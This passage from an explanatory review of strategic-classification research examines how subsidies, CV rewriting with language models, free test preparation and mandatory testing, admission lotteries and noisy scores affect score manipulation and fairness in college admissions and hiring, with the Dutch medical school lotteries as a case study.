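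The theorem proves only that such cases exist. Hu and colleagues give two more examples to show that the first is not an isolated case, but they don't estimate how common the problem is, and in one of the two the effect is tiny. In that example, raising a score costs 3 per unit in A and 4 in B, and the college counts false rejections twice as heavily as false acceptances. The college pays only 0.6% of B's costs and raises the cutoff from 0.55 to about 0.552. Hu and colleagues also consider a flat subsidy, which covers each B candidate's costs up to a fixed amount. Some individuals can then gain, but both groups can still lose on average.

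The running example suggests that subsidies can do harm when the college's original cutoff was low. If the college weighed subsidies in the same way, it would pay about 45% of B's costs, and members of B could add 0.18 to their scores instead of 0.10. A college that had used a cutoff of 0.75 could keep it. It would wrongly reject 6.7% of B instead of 15%, and no candidate would be worse off. But a college that had used 0.60 would raise its cutoff to at least 0.68 to keep out unqualified members of B. It was already accepting every qualified member of B, so none of them would gain a place, and one with a skill of 0.55 would pay 0.73 instead of 0.50 to reach the cutoff.

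A subsidy is therefore safest where the cutoff is already as high as the college would ever want it. This can happen because most applicants belong to A, because the college mainly wants to avoid false acceptances, or because costs are convex.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is for the college to keep classifying candidates as it did before the subsidy. This protects B but makes the college's decisions less accurate. If the college in their main example kept the cutoff at 0.398 while paying the same share of costs, qualified members of B would pay 44% less than before. Unqualified members of B with honest scores as low as 0.232 could also afford to get in, and the college would still wrongly accept 12.8% of A. A college that cares only about its own mistakes would not do this, so the remedy needs a college with other aims or an outside funder that insists on a fixed cutoff.

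In their remaining example, the college and both groups would all have preferred that nobody could manipulate. The college could then set a cutoff of 0.35 on unmanipulated scores and misjudge 5% of each group, and no candidate would spend anything. With manipulation and no subsidy, it misjudges 9% of each group.

### More time for everyone

Beyhaghi and colleagues study a subsidy of time in a model where a score is skill multiplied by effort. The subsidy adds the same amount to every student's effort budget, because the school can't see who is skilled or disadvantaged. Students may use the extra time for the test or for leisure. An outside body, such as a city scholarship programme that supports applicants to a selective public high school, pays for the subsidy. Their example is free postal pickup and delivery, and free childcare would work the same way.

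In the earlier example, one student has a skill of 0.8 and a budget of 0.5, and the other has a skill of 0.5 and a budget of 1. Suppose the school wants only students with a skill of 0.8, and a place is worth one unit of effort. No ordinary cutoff admits the first student and rejects the second. The first can score at most 0.4, and the second can match that with an effort of 0.8, which is less than the place is worth.

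If a subsidy adds 0.125 to both budgets, the skilled student can score 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The other student has a budget of 1.125, but a score of 0.5 would take an effort of 1, the whole value of a place. Beyhaghi and colleagues assume that students who would only break even don't try, so a cutoff of 0.5 admits only the skilled student. In their model, which has two levels of skill, a large enough subsidy always makes perfect selection possible. It lets students make more effort, but the value of a place still limits how much effort the less skilled are willing to make. If there were many levels of skill, students who only just qualified would need budgets close to the full value of a place.

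Smaller subsidies also help the school. Under the best admission rule, which involves a lottery, the chance of admission rises with the score just fast enough to make up for a low-skill student's extra effort. Low-skill students therefore gain nothing by doing more, and most take the extra time as leisure. High-skill students need less effort for each point, so they gain from every point until their budget runs out. Those who haven't yet secured a place use the extra time to raise their scores.

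The school can't lose from the subsidy, even if it has to accept it. Beyhaghi and colleagues prove that, whatever rule the school used before, it can find a new one under which every high-skill student is at least as likely to be admitted as before and no low-skill student is more likely to be.

Students can lose, however. If the old cutoff of the school in the example was 0.4, the skilled student used to get in with an effort of 0.5 and now needs 0.625. The extra effort uses up all the extra time, so this student is no better off. The less skilled student loses a place that was worth 0.2 more than the effort it took and gets 0.125 of free time in return. If the old cutoff was 0.5, the skilled student gains a place and nobody loses. Beyhaghi and colleagues note the similarity to Hu and colleagues' result, but they don't conclude that students would usually be harmed, because a school might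 not choose the rule used in their proof.

### Rewriting every CV

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer make up for applicants' unequal AI tools by rewriting every CV with its own language model and scoring both versions. An applicant passes if either version, or "ticket", reaches the cutoff. The employer doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to.

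Their model divides a CV into substance, such as years of experience, and style. A language model keeps the substance and replaces the style with one drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the language model, not on the applicant's original style. Using a language model costs nothing, and applicants submit whichever version scores higher. The two groups have equally good CVs before rewriting, but the advantaged group has a better language model. The employer accepts as many qualified people as it can without accepting anyone unqualified, like the college that chooses 0.75 in the running example.

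Suppose that a qualified applicant's original CV falls short of the cutoff. Let $r_g$ be the chance that a rewrite by their group's model also falls short, and $r_H$ the same chance for the employer's model. The employer rejects the applicant only if both rewrites fail, so

$$\text{chance of rejection} = r_g \times r_H.$$

The gap between the groups is therefore multiplied by $r_H$. For example, suppose rewrites succeed 60% of the time with the model used by the advantaged group, A, 20% with the model used by the other group, B, and 50% with the employer's. The scheme then raises acceptance from 60% to 80% in A and from 20% to 60% in B, so the gap falls from 40 points to 20.

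Cohen and colleagues prove that neither group's qualified members lose, the gap between them doesn't grow and accuracy doesn't fall, as long as the employer's best cutoff stays the same. This condition protects candidates from the subsidy paradox. It holds if the employer's model is no better than the advantaged group's. The cutoff is then already high enough to stop unqualified applicants who have the best model, so a second rewrite by an equal or weaker model can't get them in.

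The employer could also rewrite each CV many times. After $n$ rewrites, the gap is $r_H^n$ times its original size, so ten rewrites in the example would shrink it from 40 points to 0.04. In the limit, the employer accepts every applicant whose CV its model could ever lift over the cutoff and rejects everyone else, regardless of group. This result requires the employer's model to be at least as good as any applicant's. Both guarantees therefore apply together only when the employer and the advantaged group have equally good models.

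Giving applicants many rewrites is risky if the cutoff is not perfect. An unqualified applicant with a 1% chance of success on each rewrite has a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The rewrites may also be less independent than assumed in the model. When Cohen and colleagues ran CVs through the same language model twice, the second pass changed little.

They tested the two-ticket scheme on 520 real CVs from the technology sector, half from project managers and half from designers. An open-source program scored each CV by how closely its wording matched a job advertisement. The employer and a random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, while the other applicants had a weaker model or none. The table shows averages over 500 random splits of the data. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of qualified applicants accepted.

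| Job | Other group's tool | Qualified accepted, one ticket | Qualified accepted, two tickets | Gap, one ticket | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Project manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
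| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | −1 point |

The scheme helped most when the other group had no AI at all. When that group used GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, there was little left to correct, so a good free model may close much of the gap without any action by employers. Even with two tickets, the employer rejected most of the qualified applicants for both jobs. The experiment also counted any CV from someone in the right occupation as qualified, so it doesn't show whether the scheme finds the best designers among designers, which is what most employers want to know.

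### Whether polish hides anything

Rewriting everyone's CV does no harm if bad writing only makes a CV harder to read, but it destroys information if bad writing is a sign of a bad worker. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, which supports the first view. In the summer of 2021, the researchers offered a random half of 480,948 people joining an online job platform help with spelling, grammar and style from older writing software. The weakest writers' writing improved most. Those offered help were 8% more likely to be hired, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. Employers were just as satisfied with them, rating them 8.84 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.835 for the others.

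That software suggested corrections to what people had written themselves, whereas language models can write the whole text, and the evidence on them is less encouraging. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which generative AI made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that help from language models didn't get weaker applicants more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages of their cover letters that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Giving everyone the same tool may therefore shift the advantage to applicants who can write a convincing letter without it.

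The 2021 experiment also can't show what would happen if everyone had help. If employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, some of the people who got help will have taken jobs from people who didn't. Van Inwegen and colleagues expect this effect to be small on their platform, where newcomers compete with many established workers.

### Free test preparation

Many students don't use free preparation even after asking for it, although in theory candidates use a subsidy whenever it makes a place worth the effort. ACT, the organisation behind the test of that name, ran a randomised trial of its own online course, described in *No Pain, No Gain* (Sanchez and Cruce, 2019). The researchers emailed 87,718 students who were about to retake the test and had not prepared for it the first time. Of the 7,085 who said they wanted the course, 2,553 got it free and another 2,553 served as a control group.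 The course held about 200 hours of material, and students had five to six weeks to use it.

*Exam ready* (Brookings, 2025), a review of the evidence, describes a trial in which students given free access to a preparation course scored no differently from the comparison group. More than half of the students with free access never opened the course, and the rest spent an average of 2.1 hours on it. That averages about an hour or less per student with free access, so the trial provides little evidence about what serious preparation can do. It does show that removing the price is not enough. Low use was not limited to students who got the course for free, since about half of those who had paid $39.95 for it never used it either.

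Free preparation for the SAT has had a similar problem. Since 2015, the College Board, which runs the SAT, has offered a free online course with Khan Academy, a non-profit education site. Its first analysis linked six to eight hours of practice to a gain of 90 points and 20 hours to a gain of 115, but these gains included the improvement that students normally make between a practice SAT and the real one. A later analysis found that students who practised for at least six hours scored 21 points higher than non-users, or 39 points higher if they also followed one of the recommended study methods. Only 10% of students practised for six hours. Neither study assigned students at random, so even the 21-point difference may partly reflect the motivation of those who practised.

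Randomised trials of other kinds of preparation are mostly old, and their results are mixed. Brookings describes a six-week vocabulary programme that raised scores on the SAT verbal section by about 40 points, but that section now depends much less on vocabulary. A nine-week computerised course in the late 1990s had no significant effect in a small sample. A two-year programme in 2010 that included ACT preparation also had no significant effect. Sanchez and Cruce cite several reviews that put the average benefit of test preparation at about a quarter of a standard deviation, though most of the studies they covered were small or not randomised.

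Nobody has rigorously tested the private tutoring that worries critics most, which costs $175 to $364 an hour at one large company. Students with a tutor have a timetable and someone who notices when they stop working, which students taking free online courses usually lack. If this is mainly what rich families are paying for, giving poor students the same materials won't equalise the means. The trials also gave students study materials but no extra time, so they didn't test Beyhaghi and colleagues' proposal.

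### Free tests in school hours

Some US states require all public high school students to take the SAT or ACT, and pay the test fee for them. This gives colleges scores for students who would otherwise have had none. Unlike a coaching subsidy, it doesn't help anyone inflate a score, so it gives colleges no reason to raise the cutoff to guard against manipulation. If places are limited, the cutoff may still rise because there are more good applicants.

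The policy finds many qualified students. *ACT for All* (Hyman, 2017) studied Michigan, which introduced the policy in 2007. For every ten poor students who had scored well enough to be considered ready for college, another five would have done so but had taken neither test. In UConn Today's *Free Admissions Tests Help More Poor Students Go to College*, Hyman said the policy increased the supply of such students by 50%.

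Hyman found that Michigan's policy produced only small increases in enrolment at four-year colleges. Chalkbeat's *When states pay for the SAT or ACT* reports a larger increase in Maine, of about 2 to 3 percentage points. Because a test is cheap, Michigan's policy still raised enrolment more per dollar than college tuition aid did.

It is less certain that poor students gain the most. Wisconsin made the ACT compulsory in 2015, and Education Research Report's *Economically (Dis)advantaged Students’ College Attendance Under Mandatory College and Career Readiness Assessments* (2023) summarises a study that found higher college attendance among middle- and high-income students but no effect on low-income students. By contrast, NCRERN's *College Entrance Exam Taking*, a Harvard summary of the evidence, describes a similar policy after which low-income test-takers went to more selective colleges,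 while richer ones did not. The findings are compatible because one concerns whether students went to college and the other concerns which colleges they attended. But the Wisconsin result shows that a free test can widen the income gap in attendance if richer students are more able to act on a good score.

Waiving fees later in the process seems to do little by itself. In a randomised trial with 785,000 low- and middle-income students, the College Board sent brochures and emails about applying to college and offered some students application-fee waivers as well. Enrolment hardly changed. A more specific offer worked much better in Michigan. Researchers wrote to high-achieving students from low-income families about a full-tuition scholarship at the University of Michigan that didn't require the federal financial aid form. Most could already have expected similar aid. According to Chalkbeat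 (2019), students who received the letter were 15 percentage points more likely to enrol at the university, and many of them would otherwise not have gone to college.

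## Lotteries and noisier scores

Under a fixed cutoff, a single point can decide whether a candidate gets a place. In the running example, members of A pay 4 per unit of score and members of B pay 10. A member of A with a skill of 0.46 will spend 0.96 to reach a cutoff of 0.70, because a score of 0.69 would not earn a place. If the chance of acceptance instead rose gradually with the score, each extra point would raise that chance only slightly, and fewer candidates would pay for it. A lottery like this favours skill over resources if unskilled candidates are the first to stop paying.

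### Why the less skilled give up first

In the model by Beyhaghi and colleagues, where a score is skill multiplied by effort, the unskilled do stop first. If a place is worth one unit of effort, a student with skill $s$ and effort budget $b$ needs an effort of $q/s$ to score $q$, and will consider it only if

$$\frac{q}{s} \le \min\{b,\, p\},$$

where $p$ is the chance of admission that the score brings.

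When admission is certain ($p = 1$), only the budget holds students back, so a rich student of modest skill can match a skilled poor one. If the school lowers $p$, the same effort brings a smaller chance of admission. Low-skill students drop out first because they need more effort for each point. The lowest skill at which a score of $q$ is worth the effort is $q/p$. For a score of 1, the minimum skill is 1 if admission is certain, 1.25 if the chance is 80%, and 2 if it is 50%. This minimum doesn't depend on budget, so more time doesn't help an unskilled student meet it.

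Lotteries are useful here only because budgets differ. If every student had the same budget, the school could multiply that budget by the skill level it requires and use the result as a fixed cutoff, which would admit exactly the qualified students.

### The best schedule of chances

Beyhaghi and colleagues find the best admission rule when candidates have one of two skill levels, $s_L$ below the school's requirement or $s_H$ above it, and one of finitely many budgets, which may be correlated with skill. They prove that under some optimal rule, the chance of admission rises with the score at a constant rate of $1/s_L$, with at most one upward jump, until it reaches 1.

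This rate exactly offsets the effort that low-skill students need for one more point. A steeper schedule would give those students a reason to work for higher scores. A flatter one would reward skilled students with small budgets less for their points without deterring anyone else.

A jump raises the chances of skilled poor students, but it also lets in some low-skill ones. Under the theorem, the jump can occur only at a score of zero or at the highest score that low-skill students with some particular budget can reach. After a jump, the chance of admission must reach 1 at the highest score that high-skill students with some budget can reach. With $n$ budgets, this leaves on the order of $n^2$ schedules, so a computer can try them all.

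### A worked example

In this illustration, a student's skill is either 1.25 or 2, their budget is either 0.5 or 1, and the four types of student are equally common. For each student it admits, the school gains the student's skill minus 1.6. It could use a fixed cutoff of 1, or a lottery in which the chance of admission is 0.8 times the score, up to a maximum of 1.

| Student | Highest possible score | School's gain if admitted | Chance with cutoff of 1 | Chance with lottery |
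|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, rich | 2 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Skilled, poor | 1 | 0.40 | 100% | 80% |
| Unskilled, rich | 1.25 | −0.35 | 100% | 0% |
| Unskilled, poor | 0.625 | −0.35 | 0% | 0% |

This cutoff yields an average gain of 0.1125 per applicant, and no other fixed cutoff does better. Any cutoff low enough to admit the skilled poor student also admits the unskilled rich one. A cutoff of 1.25 or more excludes both and yields only 0.10.

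The school gains 0.18 from the lottery, compared with 0.20 if it could see skill directly. An unskilled student who scores $q$ has a $0.8q$ chance of admission, but reaching that score takes an effort of $q/1.25 = 0.8q$. The student therefore breaks even at every score and, as before, doesn't try. A skilled student needs only $0.5q$ of effort for the same chance and so gains from every extra point. The poor skilled student stops at a score of 1, where the budget runs out, and the rich one stops at 1.25, where admission is certain.

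The search confirms that this is the best possible lottery. One alternative gives everyone with a positive score at least a 20% chance and admits all the skilled students, but yields only 0.165. Another puts the jump at a score of 0.625 and yields 0.139. If the school required a skill of 1.4 instead of 1.6, admitting an unskilled student would do less harm, and the first alternative would become the best rule.

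Inequality remains under the lottery. A rich student with a skill of 2 is certain to get a place, but a poor student with the same skill has an 80% chance because they have less time. In this example, the lottery benefits the school by keeping out unskilled rich students, but it leaves skilled poor students worse off than a fixed cutoff of 1, which would guarantee them a place for the same effort.

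That comparison changes if places are scarce. The cutoff of 1 admits 75% of applicants, and the lottery admits only 45%. If a school had places for only 45%, any fixed cutoff that stayed within that limit would exclude all the poor students, while the lottery would give the skilled poor students an 80% chance of admission.

The lottery also depends on the school knowing how skilled the unqualified students are. If their skill were 1.3 instead of 1.25, each point would be worth slightly more to them than the effort it takes, and they would all work as hard as they could. The school's gain would fall from 0.18 to 0.066, well below the 0.125 it could get from a fixed cutoff. A small safety margin prevents this: if the chance of admission were 0.75 times the score, students with a skill of 1.3 would stay away and the school would still gain 0.175. The theorem doesn't cover populations with many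 levels of skill, where some unqualified students are almost as skilled as the qualified ones and a lottery can't deter them as effectively.

### Lotteries that leave no reason to manipulate

Braverman and Garg study lotteries in the basic model of honest scores and manipulation. They judge a rule by its accuracy minus what qualified candidates actually spend. Unlike social burden, this measure doesn't count what candidates who gave up would have had to spend to pass.

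They prove that, for a broad class of costs, some rule that is best by this measure gives nobody a reason to manipulate. Such a rule satisfies

$$f(y) - f(x) \le c(x, y)$$

for all scores $x$ and $y$, where $f$ is the chance of acceptance and $c(x, y)$ is the cost of moving from $x$ to $y$. In other words, the extra chance from a higher score is never worth more than the score costs.

The proof converts any rule into one of this kind. Each candidate's new chance of acceptance at their honest score equals the best result they could get under the old rule, measured as the chance of acceptance minus the cost of manipulation. This can't raise an unqualified candidate's chance, but it may lower a qualified candidate's chance by at most what they save on manipulation. The argument therefore holds only if spending matters at least as much as accuracy.

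In the running example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at a score of 0.625. That is a rate of 4 per unit of score. Members of A give up just as much to raise their scores, so they gain nothing from manipulation. Members of B give up more, so they have even less reason to manipulate. Everyone submits an honest score, and both groups face the same chances at every level of skill. The college misjudges 6.25% of applicants, compared with 7.5% under the best single cutoff if the groups are of equal size.

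The lottery makes errors near the line, where it accepts some applicants who fall just short of qualifying and rejects some who just qualify. A fixed cutoff makes errors because A's and B's costs differ. In this example, the lottery is more accurate whenever B's cost per unit is more than twice A's. If the costs were equal, a fixed cutoff would make no errors and the lottery would only add them.

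A lottery doesn't correct a biased test. If the test understates B's skill by 0.1, the lottery accepts 50% of A and 40% of B, the same rates as a cutoff of 0.50 when nobody manipulates. This is still better than the 55% and 30% that the college accepts with a biased test, unequal costs and a fixed cutoff of 0.70.

Lotteries can also help when everyone faces the same costs but the scale has no room for a higher cutoff. Braverman and Garg give an example in which half of the candidates have a score of 1 and half have a score of 2. Only those with a 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the decision-maker accepts only 2s, everyone submits a 2, and the accuracy is 0.5. If it also accepts half of those who submit a 1, moving up raises a candidate's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which is worth no more than the move costs, so nobody moves up. The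 decision-maker then accepts all the qualified candidates and half of the others, for an accuracy of 0.75.

Geary and Gouk (2025) study decisions based on several features in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. They point out that the best lottery over rules is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, because a lottery can give one rule all the probability. They argue that the best lottery is strictly better when the best fixed rule makes mistakes and another, equally good rule would call for different manipulation. For example, a college could toss a coin to choose between a rule based on exams and one based on essays, so that preparing for only one might be wasted. Geary and Gouk's proof assumes that when a candidate prepares for the wrong rule, the college always avoids a mistake. This is plausible for unqualified candidates, but when the cutoff is high, qualified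 candidates also have to prepare, and the college rejects some of them because they prepared for the wrong rule.

### Adding noise to the score

A decision-maker can get a similar effect with a fixed cutoff on a less precise score. In the example with two scores, suppose the test always gives qualified candidates a 2 and gives unqualified candidates a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. Accepting only 2s then gives candidates the same chances of acceptance as the lottery, and accuracy again rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Without manipulation, noise like this could only make the decisions worse.

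Braverman and Garg also use noise to treat two groups more equally. In their example of two equally qualified groups, a precise cutoff serves the minority poorly whether that group's costs are higher or lower than the majority's, because the most accurate compromise lies closer to the majority's best cutoff. The proof assumes that the groups' best cutoffs differ by at most one standard deviation of the candidates' underlying scores.

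The minority gets the less accurate decisions in both cases, but it fares worse when the errors are wrongful rejections. In the running example, a college with a majority from A wrongly rejects members of B. With a majority from B, it chooses a cutoff of 0.60 and wrongly accepts members of A.

If the noise is large enough that nobody in either group wants to manipulate, the difference in costs no longer matters, and two equally qualified groups get equally accurate decisions. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, one more unit of underlying score raises the chance of passing a cutoff by at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Nobody manipulates if this is no more than the cost per unit in the group with the lower cost. In the running example, A's cost of 4 per unit requires a standard deviation of at least about 0.10.

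| Rule | A accepted | B accepted | Applicants misjudged | Average spent, A | Average spent, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.675 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Lottery between 0.375 and 0.625 | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.50 on a noisy score | 50% | 50% | 8.0% | 0 | 0 |

Noise is slightly less accurate here than the best fixed cutoff, but it would be more accurate if B's costs were more than about 2.75 times A's. Braverman and Garg use an example in which one group's costs are ten times the other's to prove that noise can raise overall accuracy. By their formulas, a precise score preserves about 88% of the advantage that selection without manipulation would have over rejecting everyone, and a noisy score about 91%.

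The noise has to be the same for both groups. In Garg, Li and Monachou's model, a test that is noisier only for B hurts B. The noise also has to be outside the candidates' control, which is doubtful when people can retake the test. If a candidate has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt and the college counts only the highest score, taking the test twice raises the chance to 51%. Low-income students retake the SAT less often, so making it noisier without limiting retakes could widen the gap.

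### The temptation to abandon the lottery

A lottery works only if candidates believe the decision-maker will go through with it, but once they have responded, the decision-maker no longer benefits from it. In the running example, the lottery leads everyone to submit an honest score, so the college could then drop the lottery, apply a cutoff of 0.50, and judge everyone correctly. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker can do still better by breaking its promise after seeing the scores.

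The school in Beyhaghi and colleagues' model has the same problem. In the worked example, only skilled students work for a place, so the school wants every student the lottery turns away. Admitting them all would raise its gain from 0.18 to 0.20. But if students came to expect this, the unskilled rich student would again work for a score of 1, and the gain would fall to 0.1125.

The Netherlands for decades used a national lottery to allocate places at medical schools. Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place* describes a 17-year-old with an average of 9.6 out of 10 in her final exams who lost the draw in a year when 6,072 people applied for 1,750 places. Erasmus University tried to admit her anyway, and the government reprimanded it.

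The Dutch universities had little power to break the promise because a government agency ran the draw. Noisier scores also bind a decision-maker, because a college that sees only an imprecise score can't go back to the precise one. Braverman and Garg suggest that restricting the information a decision-maker receives may be easier than making it ignore information it already has. But reporting scores in broad bands wouldn't be enough, because the edge of a band can become a new cutoff.

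### When there are many institutions

Most applicants can apply to several colleges, which makes a lottery at any one of them less effective at deterring manipulation. Suppose two colleges use the lottery from the running example with the same test but separate draws, and each applicant needs only one place. Near the bottom of the schedule, the chance of getting at least one place now rises at a rate of 8 per unit of score instead of 4. Members of A, whose manipulation cost is 4 per unit, start manipulating again, while members of B, whose cost is 10, do not. To prevent this, the colleges would need a common draw or schedules that rise more slowly with score.

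Colleges also have little reason to cooperate. Braverman and Garg note that a single college has only a small effect on how candidates behave across the market. If the others keep their lotteries, it can drop its own and pick the applicants with the best honest scores, relying on the other lotteries to deter manipulation. A national draw avoids both problems but requires someone with authority over all the colleges.

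### Different outcomes for identical candidates

A lottery can accept one of two identical candidates and reject the other. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that some jurisdictions don't allow this. The outcome can also have a large effect on a candidate's earnings. *The Returns to Medical School* (Ketel, Leuven and colleagues, 2016) compared winners and losers of the Dutch medical school lotteries and found that, in every year after graduation, doctors earned at least 20% more than they would have in their next-best occupation.

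A fixed cutoff gives opposite results to candidates who differ by a fraction of a point. A lottery gives identical candidates equal chances, and it can give similar candidates similar chances. Zuo and Khalili designed their lottery to do this. They choose the cutoff at random and limit the probability that it falls in any small range. This limit keeps both the chance of acceptance and the expected spending from jumping between similar candidates.

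To find the most accurate lottery of this kind, they divide the range of possible cutoffs into narrow bins and estimate the error rate in each. They then set each bin's probability with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints. If there are no further constraints, the solution gives the most accurate bin the maximum allowed probability, then the next most accurate, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

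They tested the method on 5,000 simulated borrowers, based on the credit scores of Black and white Americans, and on 18,692 law students, to predict who would pass the bar exam. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect decisions and falls with both false acceptances and false rejections. To find the steepest change, the difference between two people's chances of acceptance is divided by the distance between their features, and the largest result for any pair is taken.

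| Data | Rule | F1 score | Steepest change | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Fixed cutoff | 0.986 | 4.42 | 0.355 |
| Credit | Random cutoff, strictest limit | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.355 |
| Law school | Fixed cutoff | 0.680 | 3.16 | 0.443 |
| Law school | Random cutoff, loosest limit | 0.587 | 0.56 | 0.476 |
| Law school | Random cutoff, strictest limit | 0.545 | 0.18 | 0.350 |

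The credit result is less impressive than it looks because that test involved almost no manipulation. At the assumed costs of manipulation, a borrower could gain at most 0.1 units of score, while the smoothest lottery needs a scale at least 10 units long. On the law school data, where students could gain a full unit, smoothing reduced accuracy much more. The gap between racial groups didn't consistently shrink as the lottery became smoother. Zuo and Khalili can limit that gap, but they use a separate lottery for each group, which raises the same legal problems as separate cutoffs. On the credit data, reducing the gap from 0.115 to 0.050 lowered the F1 score from 0.857 to 0.756.

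Zuo and Khalili's lottery also works differently from the others because of its timing. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes lotteries by whether candidates learn the result of the draw before they respond. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' model and in Braverman and Garg's, candidates must act before the draw, and the uncertainty deters them. Zuo and Khalili calculate costs as if candidates knew the cutoff, so everyone who can afford to reach it still does.

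Suppose the college in the running example draws a cutoff at random between 0.60 and 0.75 and then announces it. Within each group, the chance of admission now rises smoothly with skill, but a member of A with a skill of 0.5 is certain to get in, while a member of B with the same skill has no chance. The college still misjudges 7.5% of applicants. To reduce the advantage of easier manipulation, it would have to draw the cutoff after candidates had submitted their scores.

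### The Dutch medical lotteries

The old Dutch system resembled the schedules in these models. *Rationales for a Lottery Among the Qualified to Select Medical Trainees* (ten Cate, 2021) reports that the government introduced a national lottery for medical schools in 1972. It became a weighted lottery in which applicants with outstanding final grades had three times the chance of those who had only just passed. About a third of applicants got in, and those who lost could try again in each of the next two years. An applicant who could afford to wait, and had a one-in-three chance each time, would have had about a 70% chance of getting in over three draws.

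*Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* describes a later rule that guaranteed a place to anyone with an average of at least 8 out of 10. This protected the most successful pupils from bad luck, but it also brought back a sharp cutoff, which gave someone with an average of 7.9 a reason to pay for tutoring.

The weighted lottery lost public support because of the applicants it rejected. Ten Cate dates the change to 1996, when an outstanding school-leaver appealed after losing three times. From 2000, the government let universities select a growing share of their students, and in 2017 it abolished the lottery.

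Selection gave applicants more reason to spend money and time. Candidates with rich parents could take expensive courses to prepare for the selection tests. In Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system*, more than forty students said that they had repeated a year of school to raise their average grade.

When Dutch health programmes moved from a weighted lottery to selection, inequality grew in some respects but not in others. *Selection for health professions education leads to increased inequality of opportunity* followed three cohorts of Dutch 16-year-olds, more than 600,000 people in all, and examined who got into medicine, dentistry and two related subjects. The advantage of wealth hardly changed. In the cohort that applied when most places were still filled by weighted lottery, the odds of admission for applicants from the wealthiest tenth of families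 were 1.29 times those for other applicants. Under full selection, the figure was 1.28.

But new advantages appeared under full selection. Having a parent in a health profession multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by 1.27. Applicants with a Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Dutch Caribbean background had 0.72 times the odds of applicants without a migration background. Neither factor had been significant in the earlier cohort. Other things may have changed between the cohorts, so these figures don't isolate the effect of ending the lottery. Most of the underrepresentation of poorer pupils arose earlier, when schools sorted children into academic and vocational tracks at about age 12, and a lottery among applicants can't correct that.

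Parliament has since made lotteries legal again. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Minister wants institutions to better explain selection procedures*, the education minister counted 26 degree programmes that would use a lottery for 2025–2026. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that three of the eight medical programmes now admit students entirely by lottery. Utrecht fills 238 of its places by lottery, about 80%, and selects students for the other 59.

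The new medical lotteries at Groningen, Amsterdam and Nijmegen give every eligible applicant the same chance, regardless of grades. The University of Groningen's *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) rules out weighted lotteries on the grounds that equal opportunity and selection are conflicting aims. Beyhaghi and colleagues' result suggests that they need not conflict, because a lottery in which the chance of admission rises with the score can give a skilled poor student a better chance than a less skilled rich one.

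Giving everyone an equal chance in a lottery makes more sense when nearly all applicants are good enough and there are simply too few places. Dutch medical applicants, for example, have already completed a demanding academic track with the required science subjects, and ten Cate argues that the remaining differences between them are often spurious or irrelevant. In the running example, where half of the applicants are unqualified, such a lottery would misjudge half of all applicants.

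Studies of students' later performance mostly support this view. Ten Cate reports that selected students did slightly better in medical school in some studies, but that the evidence was inconclusive overall and no study had reported differences after graduation. *Effects of medical school selection on student motivation*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, also finds only small gains from selection, perhaps because nearly all Dutch medical students do well.

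Meeuwsen, Kurysheva and colleagues (2025), in *Student Selection*, compared biomedical students admitted by weighted lottery with others admitted by selection. The selected students were more likely to pass their first year and to finish within four years. Differences in characteristics such as age, gender and school grades explained this advantage, so the researchers don't credit the admission procedure. The procedure may still deserve some credit, because selection is supposed to work by picking students with promising characteristics. But a lottery weighted more steeply by grades might have picked many of the same students.

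## Giving the manipulable score less weight or making it optional

A lottery weakens the incentive to manipulate by leaving part of the decision to chance. A college can also weaken it by giving the score less weight, so that each extra point earns a smaller reward. But this also reduces the reward for real skill. The best compromise depends on how much candidates differ in their ability to manipulate, which the college usually can't see.

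### How hidden differences muddle a score

A candidate's manipulation ability is how far they will raise their score for a given reward, and it is high when their manipulation cost is low. If everyone had the same manipulation ability, everyone would add the same number of points and the college could subtract them. If abilities differ, a high score can come from a strong candidate or a well-coached one. The differences may be large. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that 78% of high-income US students use a test preparation service, compared with 8% of lower-income students.

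Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call such information muddled, a term from their companion paper *Muddled Information*. They ask how much weight a decision-maker should put on it. The reward in their model rises steadily with the score, as a merit scholarship might, instead of jumping at a cutoff. Let $h$ be a candidate's honest score, $g$ their manipulation ability and $w$ the weight the college puts on the submitted score $s$. A larger weight makes each point more valuable, so candidates add more points:

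$$s = h + w g.$$

The college wants each reward to match the honest score. Suppose that $h$ and $g$ are unrelated, and measure both from their averages in units that give each a variance of 1. The error in a candidate's reward is then

$$w s - h = w^2 g - (1 - w)\,h,$$

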